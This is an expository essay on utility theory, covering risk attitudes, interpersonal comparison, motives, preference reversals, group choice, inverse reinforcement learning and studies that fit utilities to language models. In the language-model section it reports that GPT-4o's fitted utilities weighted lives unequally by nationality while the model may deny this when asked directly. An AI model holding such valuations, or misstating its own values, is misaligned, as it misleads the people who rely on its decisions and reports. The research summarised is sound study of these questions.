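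Earlier, we gave 25 a utility of 0.5 and 100 a utility of 1 because a woman was indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. Perhaps 25 would give her half the satisfaction of 100, or perhaps it would give her only a quarter and she dislikes risking it on a coin toss.

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who both prefer $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory can represent their preference only with utility functions on which the second $50 adds less than the first. That is right about Alice, but wrong about Bob if utility is supposed to measure how much he values money.

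Buchak proposes a theory with room for both. To evaluate a gamble with two outcomes, we start from the utility of the worse outcome and add the possible gain, weighted by a function r of the probability p of getting the better one:

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that Bob's r(p) is p² and his utility for money is the amount. A fair coin flip for 100 or nothing is then worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 to him. On Buchak's account, the 0.25 reflects how far he will accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. It is not a desire, and it isn't a mistaken belief either, because he knows that the coin is fair.

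Now let Alice's utility for money be its square root, a milder version of her original case, and let her maximise expected utility. For a chance p of winning a prize X and otherwise nothing, her expected utility is p√X, which is also her utility for a sure p²X. Bob values the same gamble at p²X. No number of "prize or nothing" gambles can tell them apart, but a gamble that always pays something can:

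| Gamble | Sure sum Alice finds equally good | Sure sum Bob finds equally good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even chance of 100 or 0 | 25 | 25 |
| One-in-four chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Even chance of 100 or 25 | 56.25 | 43.75 |
| Even chance of 200 or 100 | About 146 | 125 |

The woman whose scale we built switched at 56 when we offered her an even chance of 25 or 100, so she isn't Bob.

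Buchak's theory also fits the choices in Allais's counterexample to independence. Someone who squares probabilities and gets 10% more utility from $2500 than from $2400 chooses the certain $2400 in the first choice and the gamble with the bigger prize in the second.

Small bets are further evidence that diminishing returns don't explain all caution. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected utility maximiser with diminishing returns who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious. So if someone refuses the small bet at every level of wealth but accepts some of the large ones, diminishing returns can't be the whole explanation for her caution.

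Defenders of expected utility can redescribe the outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that someone who misses out on a nearly certain prize gets "£0 and considerable frustration", which is worse than plain £0. This may rescue the theory, but it now attributes Bob's caution to a dread of frustration, and his utility for plain sums of money can still be linear.

The confusion partly comes from the word "utility". Earlier economists such as Jevons and Alfred Marshall used it to analyse choices without risk, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers describe choices between gambles. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit Daniel Ellsberg with first clarifying this peculiar newer sense, in 1954. The two scales needn't have the same shape, so 0.5 can be the correct utility for 25 in the newer sense even if it is wrong in the older one.

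Even when someone maximises expected utility perfectly, her gambles may not show how much she values money. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, split the utility function into two parts:

u(m) = g(f(m))

Here f(m) is how much she values an amount of money m when nothing is uncertain, and g is her attitude to risk as such. The function u(m) = 1 − e^(−0.0244m) also makes 25 as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing. One woman might have this function because each extra unit of money is worth less to her, while risk itself doesn't bother her. Another might value every unit equally but dislike risk. They will make the same choice between any two gambles for money, so Buchak's kind of test can't distinguish them.

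To tell them apart, we need a second good to compare with money when nothing is uncertain. Suppose both women like free afternoons. The first would give up as many afternoons for her first 25 as for the next 75, because both sums add the same amount to f, while the second would give up three times as many for the next 75. This test works only if the value of afternoons adds to the value of money without changing it, and having more afternoons doesn't change how either woman feels about monetary gambles. Alaoui and Penta show that, under these conditions, g must keep each woman's dislike of risk constant as f increases.

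They also describe how to check whether a real good is suitable. A person's trade-offs between money and the good shouldn't depend on how much of the good she has, and neither should her choices between monetary gambles. The checks can't establish that a suitable good exists, but if one does, every good that passes both checks is suitable. Someone who thinks there is no fact about how much a person values money apart from her gambles will reject the whole exercise, but then they can't say that diminishing value explains her caution.

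### Comparisons between people

The choice of unit makes no difference to what one person does, but it matters as soon as we add up different people's utilities. Suppose a town can build a pool or a library:

| | Ana | Her neighbour | Total | Total if we multiply Ana's numbers by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pool | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Library | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

The library has the higher total at first and the pool has it after the change of scale, even though Ana's choices are the same on both scales.

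Running everyone's scale from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best assumes that the two are equally far apart for everyone. Someone who needs the pool to recover from an injury would then count for no more than someone who would find it mildly pleasant.

In 1955, John Harsanyi seemed to give a powerful reason for adding up utilities. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that an observer's ranking of what is best for society satisfies them too. He also assumed that the observer respects unanimity, so that, for example, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the observer is too. Harsanyi proved that the observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

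Unanimity means the observer's number for a lottery can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two policies, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two. The observer also maximises expected utility, so her number for the coin toss must be halfway between her numbers for the two policies. The same reasoning applies at any other odds, so her number must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

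The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. If we multiply Ana's utilities by ten, we can divide her weight by ten and keep the same social ranking. Harsanyi thought we could compare different people's utilities by imagining ourselves in their positions, with their tastes.

Sen raised a deeper problem, which the economist John Weymark later made precise. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Broome calls it "the standard objection". Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi's numbers describe preferences between gambles. Suppose everyone's utility in Harsanyi's sense is the square root of their well-being, and both people have a weight of 1:

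| | Ana's well-being | Neighbour's well-being | Total well-being | Total of Harsanyi's utilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Policy B | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 |

A utilitarian would choose A, but the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is higher for B. So someone can accept all his assumptions and still reject utilitarianism as people usually understand it.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) connects the objection to ordinal utility. We could cube every lottery's expected utility and still represent the same preferences, so on this view the axioms don't single out the original numbers. Broome and Mathias Risse tried to answer this with the formal theory of measurement. Weymark accepts that they noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but denies that this feature gives Harsanyi the normative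 support he needs.

Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, questions whether there was ever a separate quantity that Harsanyi's numbers could fail to measure. The objection assumes that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning, so that one can ask how that quantity relates to utility. Greaves argues that it was indeterminate which quantity the word referred to. If so, nobody could coherently have asked Harsanyi for a closer connection between well-being and utility than he gave.

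This reply is strong if we know only that Ana is better off with one policy than another, but weaker if she can tell us roughly how much better off she is. Bob, for example, says the second $50 would please him as much as the first. If we take such reports seriously, they give "well-being" some quantitative meaning before anyone asks about gambles. The square roots in the table could then misdescribe it.

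Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) also defend the theorem's relevance, by extending a ranking of riskless options to lotteries. Their argument applies to an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being and whose ranking of lotteries meets Harsanyi's conditions. She can't use the square roots, because they would make her choose B when she has already ranked A higher. If the range of possible outcomes is rich enough, each person's utility in Harsanyi's sense has to match well-being, apart from the zero and a common unit. This connects the theorem to utilitarianism, but only for someone who already adds up well-being when there is no risk.

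No choice by Ana or her neighbour could reveal that we had compared them wrongly, because each would act the same whatever unit we used. We have to rely on other evidence, such as what they say, how they look when they hear the decision, and how long a disappointment affects them. To use it, we have to assume that people who show similar signs have roughly similar feelings, which is reasonable for most neighbours but less so for someone who never shows their feelings.

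### Motives

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Sen complained that economists had made it true by definition that people pursue their own interests. They inferred people's preferences from their choices, then assumed that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Under these definitions, an egoist, an altruist and a political militant all count as pursuing their own interests, as long as their choices are consistent.

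Sen distinguished two ways that concern for others can affect what people do. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill and you try to stop it, you are acting from sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. Sen thought that sympathy is in one sense egoistic, because other people's pain is painful to you. Commitment can lead you to choose an option that you expect to leave you worse off than another would.

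He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first boy is annoyed. Asked which apple he would have taken, he says the small one. The second boy replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since that is the apple he got. This would be a good answer if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would be glad to see his friend enjoy the large one. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small apple only because he thought he ought to. Whichever his motive, a utility function that ranks the small apple above the large one fits what he would have chosen.

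Hausman rejects the definition that makes Sen's argument necessary. He treats preferences as total evaluations, so they already include the boy's manners. Someone who acts from commitment is still doing what she prefers, but we can't infer that it benefits her.

This protects the utility function from the charge that it implies everyone is selfish, but it also means we can't learn anything about motives from the function. *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (Hodgson 2012) quotes Sen as saying that describing choices by utility gives no "independent evidence on what the person is aiming to do". Hodgson similarly criticizes economists who stretch "self-interest" until it is compatible with trust, cooperation and every other virtue. If no act could count against self-interest, we learn nothing about someone by attributing it to her.

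Sen suggested describing a person with several rankings instead of one, such as a ranking by her own interests alone, another that includes her sympathies, and a third that she acts on. She could also rank these rankings, for example by wishing she acted more on her principles. A single ranking can't show that someone is divided in this way.

We can learn about a person's motives by changing what an act does for them. In 1981, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 female students watch a woman called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Some knew they could leave soon if they refused, while others knew they would have to keep watching. The researchers also led half of the students to think Elaine was similar to them, to increase their empathy.

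| | Could soon leave | Had to keep watching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thought Elaine was different from them | 18% took her place | 64% took her place |
| Thought Elaine was similar to them | 91% took her place | 82% took her place |

If we had seen only the second column, we would have concluded that most people in both groups preferred taking Elaine's place to letting her suffer. The first column suggests that many of those who felt less empathy mainly wanted to stop watching. Those who felt more empathy helped even when they could leave and stop watching. For most of them, this rules out the selfish explanation that they helped only to avoid the sight of her suffering. It doesn't prove that their motives were selfless, because there were only 11 people in each condition and some may have helped to avoid feeling guilty afterwards.

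### Unsettled rankings

Suppose Maya has offers to work as a lawyer and as a musician, and can't say which would be better. She has to answer by Friday, so she takes one. A utility function based on her choice ranks that job higher. If we learn that she could just as easily have taken the other, we might give both jobs the same number instead.

But being undecided is different from being indifferent. Suppose the law firm adds a $500 bonus. If Maya had been indifferent, even a small bonus would decide the matter. If she was undecided, she will probably still be undecided, although she would rather have the law job with the bonus than without it. No utility function can represent this. If the two jobs have the same number, and the bonus raises the law job's number, then the law job with the bonus must have a higher number than the musician's job.

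A single forced choice can't show whether someone is indifferent or undecided, but a set of choices might. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed in 2006 that an indifferent person treats two options the same way when she compares them with others, while an undecided person may not. If Maya sometimes turns down the better-paid law job for the musician's job, and sometimes turns down the musician's job for the original law job, that is some evidence that she is undecided, though she might instead have made a mistake or changed her mind. Letting her postpone the decision at a small cost, as in the lottery experiment, gives better evidence, because someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay for more time.

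We can represent Maya's indecision with several utility functions and say that she prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. One function might give the law job 10 and the musician's job 8, while another gives them 7 and 9. Treating just one of these functions as hers would wrongly attribute to her a preference between the jobs.

Wedgwood argues in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that how much such gaps matter depends on what we take utility to be. If a utility function only redescribes someone's ranking, then Maya has a unique one only if her ranking is complete. If it measures a real strength of preference, that strength might be measurable even when her ranking has gaps and the representation theorems don't apply. Wedgwood thinks even fully rational people lack complete rankings.

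Other people have an answer whenever we ask, but it depends on how we ask. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic experiments in 1971. One of their pairs of bets was:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

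In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs. Later they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 144 students never showed it, so random mistakes can't explain the pattern. A utility function fitted to the students' prices would often get their choices wrong.

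The word "reversal" can mislead when Hodgson applies it to people who take a sure $10 over a 2% chance of $1,000, although the gamble pays $20 on average. Those people may only be risk averse, and an ordinary utility function with diminishing returns fits their choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, by contrast, ranked a single pair of bets in opposite orders, which no utility function over the bets can fit.

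The bets in that first experiment were imaginary, and economists suspected that real incentives would remove the problem. David Grether and Charles Plott tested this in 1979. When participants playing for real money chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one about 70% of the time, compared with a little over half the time when nothing was at stake.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman investigated the cause of these reversals in 1990 by adding a sure sum between the prices people gave the two bets. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. She then chooses between each bet and a certain $5. If she takes the $5 over the riskier bet, she can't really value that bet at $6. In about two-thirds of the reversals they analysed, people had overpriced the riskier bet in this way and made no other error. Only about a tenth involved circular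 choices.

So most of these people may have had a consistent ranking that the pricing task distorted, perhaps because stating a price in dollars made them think about the $16. This is some reason to trust their choices more than their prices. But choices also vary with the setting. In 2011, Levon Barseghyan and colleagues found that many American households were more risk averse when they bought home insurance than when they bought car insurance. A modeller who has data from only one kind of insurance, or one way of asking, won't notice such differences.

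### Calculation

A utility function may fit a group's behaviour very well even if nobody in it is maximising anything. Becker showed this in 1962 with imaginary buyers who choose at random from the bundles that use up their budgets.

Each buyer has 100 to spend on tea and coffee, which both cost 1. If every way of dividing the money is equally likely, the average buyer takes 50 of each. The price of tea then rises to 2, and everyone gets an extra 50 so that they can still afford the old average bundle. They can now buy up to 75 units of tea or 150 of coffee, so on average they take 37.5 of tea and 75 of coffee. Average tea purchases have fallen, as the theory of demand predicts, though no one prefers coffee to tea or has noticed the price.

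A utility function fits these averages exactly:

U(tea, coffee) = tea × coffee

Someone who maximised this function would spend half her money on each drink, whatever they cost. She would buy 50 of each before the price rise, and 37.5 and 75 after it. An economist who saw only the averages could easily conclude that a typical buyer likes to have some of both.

Becker thought his result was good news for economics because it meant that market demand can slope downwards even if individuals are irrational. That is a fair conclusion about demand, but it doesn't justify using the function to judge how much a price rise harms people. The function assigns zero utility to a bundle with no coffee, even though some of the buyers may hate coffee.

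Individual records would reveal this mistake, since random choosers like those Choi and colleagues simulated soon violate GARP. But a buyer who always spends half her money on tea and half on coffee would satisfy GARP, because her purchases perfectly fit the utility function tea × coffee, even if she has never compared two bundles.

The standard reply is that the model was never meant to describe her thinking. Friedman and Savage argued in 1948 that people choose between gambles "as if" they calculated expected utilities. They compared such people to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the equations for the paths of the balls. Whether he knows the equations doesn't matter, as long as we can predict his shots.

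This is a reasonable defence if the model's only purpose is to predict choices in familiar conditions. But different processes can produce the same choices until the conditions change. Suppose the shop starts listing green tea and black tea separately. Someone who really maximised tea × coffee, and didn't care which kind of tea she drank, would still spend half her money on coffee. Someone whose rule is to divide her money equally among the items on the list would spend a third on coffee. We can't tell from the original data which to expect.

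Sugden (2023) makes a similar distinction in a reply to four economic theorists who had discussed the value of models with maximising agents. He accepts some of the claims economists make for such models, but argues that economists use other claims to support kinds of modelling with little or no scientific value.

Critics of expected utility have often promised models that describe what really happens in people's heads, but some of these models are no easier to believe as literal descriptions than expected utility is. The later, cumulative version of prospect theory requires a calculation that few people could do on paper: rank the outcomes, add up probabilities, transform the totals, subtract neighbouring results from each other, multiply by the values of the outcomes and add everything up.

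The priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006, looks much simpler. For gambles in which the chooser can only win money, it works like this:

1. Compare the smallest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the better minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest prize. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
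3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger maximum prize.

However, people are supposed to use the heuristic only when neither gamble is clearly better. A gamble is clearly better if, for example, its average payoff is at least twice the other's. To check this, people would first have to work out the averages that the heuristic lets them avoid. They might instead judge at a glance that one gamble is much better, but the model would then need an account of how they do that.

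People may do these calculations unconsciously. Introspection can't rule this out, since people aren't aware of most of what their brains do when they catch a ball. But a good fit to their choices doesn't show that they do the calculations, because the as-if interpretation predicts the same choices.

Psychologists have looked for evidence of the process itself by hiding prizes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and recording which ones people open. Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen used this method to test the priority heuristic in 2008. Someone following the heuristic should mostly compare one gamble's prizes or probabilities with the other's. Participants often moved between a prize and its own probability instead, which suggests they were combining the two. This is evidence against the heuristic as a description of what they were doing, though it doesn't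 show that they were multiplying.

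## How far can utility functions be trusted in models of animals, groups and machines?

A household can have a utility function that describes nobody who lives in it. In an example from Guala, Vince likes the mountains and Margie likes the sea, so the family spends half of every holiday in each. If s is the number of days at the sea and m the number in the mountains, the function

U(s, m) = min{s, m}

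fits what they do. With 14 days to divide, seven in each place scores 7 and any other split scores less.

This is enough to predict next year's holiday, as long as the family keeps to its rule. It doesn't explain the holidays, because the function would fit just as well if Vince and Margie both loved variety. It is an even worse guide to acting on the family's behalf. Suppose a travel agent has booked seven days in each place and can add a free week in the mountains. An agent who trusted the function would see no point in the extra week, because min{7, 14} is still 7, even though Vince would love it and Margie could go home.

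A utility function can predict behavior as long as the pattern it describes continues. To explain the behavior, it must also match whatever produces that pattern. If we want to use it to act for someone, it must assign higher numbers to things they want, or to things that are good for them.

### Crabs and committees

We can predict choices with a utility function even if the chooser has nothing like a human mind. In a 2009 study that Guala cites, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs electric shocks and found that the crabs were more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. To model this, we could, for illustration, give a good shell a utility of 5, a poor one 2 and no shell 0, and subtract the strength of the shock while the crab stays in its shell. A shock of strength 3 should then make a crab leave a poor shell but not a good one.

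Guala thinks crabs have genuine preferences, because we can vary what they gain and lose to find the point at which they become indifferent. He says the same of laboratory mice, whose work for different kinds of water fits a demand curve. This follows from his view that preferences are dispositions, whatever causes them. But the same utility function fits a crab that feels pain and tolerates it to keep its shell, and a crab that feels nothing and has a weaker escape reflex in a snug shell. Fitting a utility function therefore can't answer Elwood and Appel's question, which was whether crabs feel pain.

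Groups can have preferences too, but these may be less orderly than those of their members. Guala describes a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Member 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| Member 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

Each member has a consistent ranking. But the university makes them vote on two candidates at a time, and this rule produces a circle in which Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one.

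If the winner of one vote faces the remaining candidate in the next, whoever enters last gets the job. Suppose the committee always votes on Smith and Jones first. Smith wins, then loses to Brown. An observer who knows only the result will give Brown the highest utility, which predicts the outcome correctly until somebody changes the order of the votes.

When one person's ranking of three cars goes in a circle, we can look for a mental shortcut and try presenting the cars differently. The committee needs a different voting rule instead. Its "beliefs" can also differ from its members'. All three may know something about Jones that has no effect on the decision because the rules forbid them to consider it. Guala suggests the slogan "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

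Some functionalists, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, are willing to attribute mental states to groups. Guala replies that doing so would be useful to scientists only if a single science of the mind could explain the preferences of people, crabs, committees and robots, which he thinks is unlikely. Either way, an assistant who had to hire the committee's favourite candidate could not identify one, because every candidate loses to one of the others.

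### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Engineers who want a machine to learn people's goals by watching them face a harder version of this problem. Their usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and does much the same job as a utility function. Most versions assume that people come close to maximising their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer without that assumption.

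They divide a person into a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her good reasoning and all her biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). If Ana always takes tea over coffee, for example, at least three descriptions fit:

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Take the drink with the highest reward |
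| −1 | 0 | Take the drink with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Take tea, whatever the rewards are |

An agent that maximises R and an agent that minimises −R do the same thing in every situation, so watching Ana for longer won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and the problem remains. Ruth's bets fitted several combinations of beliefs and values, but she wanted the prizes in all of them, whereas we can't tell from Ana's behaviour whether she likes tea or hates it.

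Choosing the simplest description doesn't settle whether Ana has a given set of goals or the opposite ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the two descriptions are about equally simple.

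Some absurd descriptions of a person are also among the simplest. Any description has to contain enough information to reproduce what the person does. "She does all this and has no goals" adds hardly anything to that, while a believable description also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A believable description of those people would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, but their point about the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

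This matters a great deal if the machine will act for Ana. Its regret is the gap between what it achieves for her and the best it could have achieved. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

We therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. It makes the probability of a choice c depend on its expected utility:

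P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β increases she picks the best option more reliably. Suppose Ana chooses tea rather than coffee 73% of the time. The odds of tea over coffee are then about 2.7, which is exp(1), so β times the difference in utility (tea's utility minus coffee's) must be 1. The difference could be 1 with β at 1, 2 with β at ½, or −1 with β at −1. If we require β to be positive, we rule out the last possibility and can conclude that Ana prefers tea. Her behaviour doesn't justify this requirement, though we all assume something like it about other people.

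Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, so a mistake that someone makes repeatedly can be taken for a preference. If someone misses every deadline because she underestimates how long her work will take, the method will tend to infer that she likes missing deadlines. Owain Evans and colleagues dealt with some cases like this by building particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model and inferring them together with the person's preferences. That works if the modeller has thought of the right biases. Other researchers try to learn the biases from data, but they still need to assume something, for instance that the person is close to rational.

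It can also help to look at how someone decides. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She has a full house that only four tens could beat, and she calls. Two opposite goals could lead to that move. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have decided from his confidence that his hand is stronger.

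If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, and it made her call whenever the cards gave her more than an even chance of winning, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If it made her call whenever Bob's manner suggested her chance was less than even, we would conclude that she wanted him to win. But first we would have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents her chance of winning. With a real Alice, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but this works only because we assume she is trying to get what she wants.

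### What language models choose

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can answer thousands of questions about what they would prefer, so researchers can test them much more thoroughly than they can test animals or groups. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

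Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities with a mean μ and a variance σ², and looked for the curves that best fitted the answers:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

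Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, preferences ran in a circle for fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples of outcomes, and utilities for lotteries came closer to the expected utility of their prizes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities fairly accurately from the models' internal activity.

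They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The low rate of cycles is good evidence of a stable ordering, but a model could produce one because it wants some outcomes more than others, because it is reporting which outcomes people usually describe as better, or because it is playing the part of an assistant with certain opinions. Forced answers also hide indecision, as they did with Maya, and a model that always answers "A" will look indifferent once we average over both orders of the options.

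The most alarming results came from comparing numbers of lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States, saving one Japanese life has the same utility as saving ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. They reported roughly this ratio for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They also note that the model may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly. We can't infer from either the curve or the denial how it would act if it had to allocate medical aid.

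Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked more closely at what can disturb such preferences. They had twelve models choose between investments with different expected returns and levels of risk. A language model picks each word, or piece of a word, by giving every candidate a score and turning the scores into probabilities. With two options and standard settings, the probability of choosing A is

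P(A) = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

This has the same form as a standard economic model of choice with random errors, so Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as utilities. They could read the scores directly from models whose internals are open to inspection. We should be careful with the word "utility" here, since a model also scores possible answers when asked for the capital of France.

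The models almost never chose in circles or picked an investment that was worse in every respect. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. Suppose that moving B up the list raises its score by 0.5:

| Original lead of A over B | Probability of A | Probability of A after the move |
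| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 88% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 43% |

The move reverses the preference only when the two options were nearly tied. This agrees with Buchanan and Foster's finding that the models' rankings were fairly stable but the strength of their preferences wasn't. A utility function fitted to one layout would still predict most choices in another.

Every model was risk-averse, but to different degrees, so a customer's portfolio could depend on which company's model she asked. Buchanan and Foster also retrained one model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified. This is useful for anyone who wants a model to invest for them, but they have to know which attitude to ask for.

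### Do the fitted preferences affect anything else?

People often work harder for outcomes they strongly prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and government policies. The fitted functions correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

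The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome went with which. There were 8,400 such pairs. To check that the panel could detect a difference in quality, Zhou and Ackerman also varied the instructions in other ways:

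| Version tested | Compared with | How often the tested version won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Explicit appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The result was no better when the gap in utility was larger, or when the models could reason before writing an essay. The appeal to do well improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. But they wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than with no outcome at stake.

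Zhou and Ackerman conclude that we shouldn't treat coherent choices as evidence that a model has desires that motivate it in other situations. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for explaining a model's behaviour by its fitted utilities. But the experiment doesn't show that the preferences have no effects. A translator on a salary may care a lot about which charity her employer supports without translating any better for it. The models may also not have taken the sponsor seriously, although the harmful outcomes did lower the quality of their work. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models of the time because of the cost.

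The fitted utilities therefore predicted further choices of the same kind very well, predicted answers to open questions about what to save moderately well, and were useless for predicting effort.

### Estimating what someone else wants

These experiments examined the models' own choices. A company might instead want a model to read a customer's description of what she likes and estimate how much she would pay for various flights. The model could do this well without wanting anything itself, and its estimates could be inconsistent even if its own choices weren't.

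*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) tested such estimates by asking for the same information in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay at most $400 for flight X and $500 for flight Y, and the flights cost $350 and $420. She would gain $50 from X and $80 from Y, so the price of Y could rise by $30 before she became indifferent. If we ask the model directly what change in the price of Y would make her indifferent, the answer should be a rise of about $30. If the answer is a fall of $20, we would book Y using the first method and X using the second.

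The study covered six models and three kinds of purchase: flights, apartments and hotels. For each kind, the researchers wrote three descriptions of a customer's preferences, which gave nine groups of questions. They asked every question 15 times to average out most of the random variation, then looked for the utility function that best fit all the answers in a group. The function could assign any value to each flight, apartment or room. The only restriction was that each extra dollar paid reduced the customer's utility by the same amount, which is reasonable for a flight but less so for rent.

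For five of the six models, no utility function fitted the average answers in any of the nine groups. For the sixth, Qwen, the researchers could rule one out in four groups. How much this matters depends on the purchase, because the best-fitting function's typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. The two methods clearly favoured different options in 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model.

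A booking program could therefore choose a different hotel if a programmer worded a question differently. The study can't show which answer is closer to what the customer wants, because it involved no real customers. People are inconsistent in similar ways, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found when students put higher prices on bets they had just turned down. Ford and colleagues suggest asking people and models the same questions to see which are less consistent, though even a perfectly consistent model could be wrong about what the customer wants.

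### Should a machine maximise a person's utility?

Much research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act according to human values, treats those values as a utility function that a machine should learn and maximise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this the "preferentist" approach. They accept that it has been very successful in economics, but think it misdescribes people and gives machines the wrong target.

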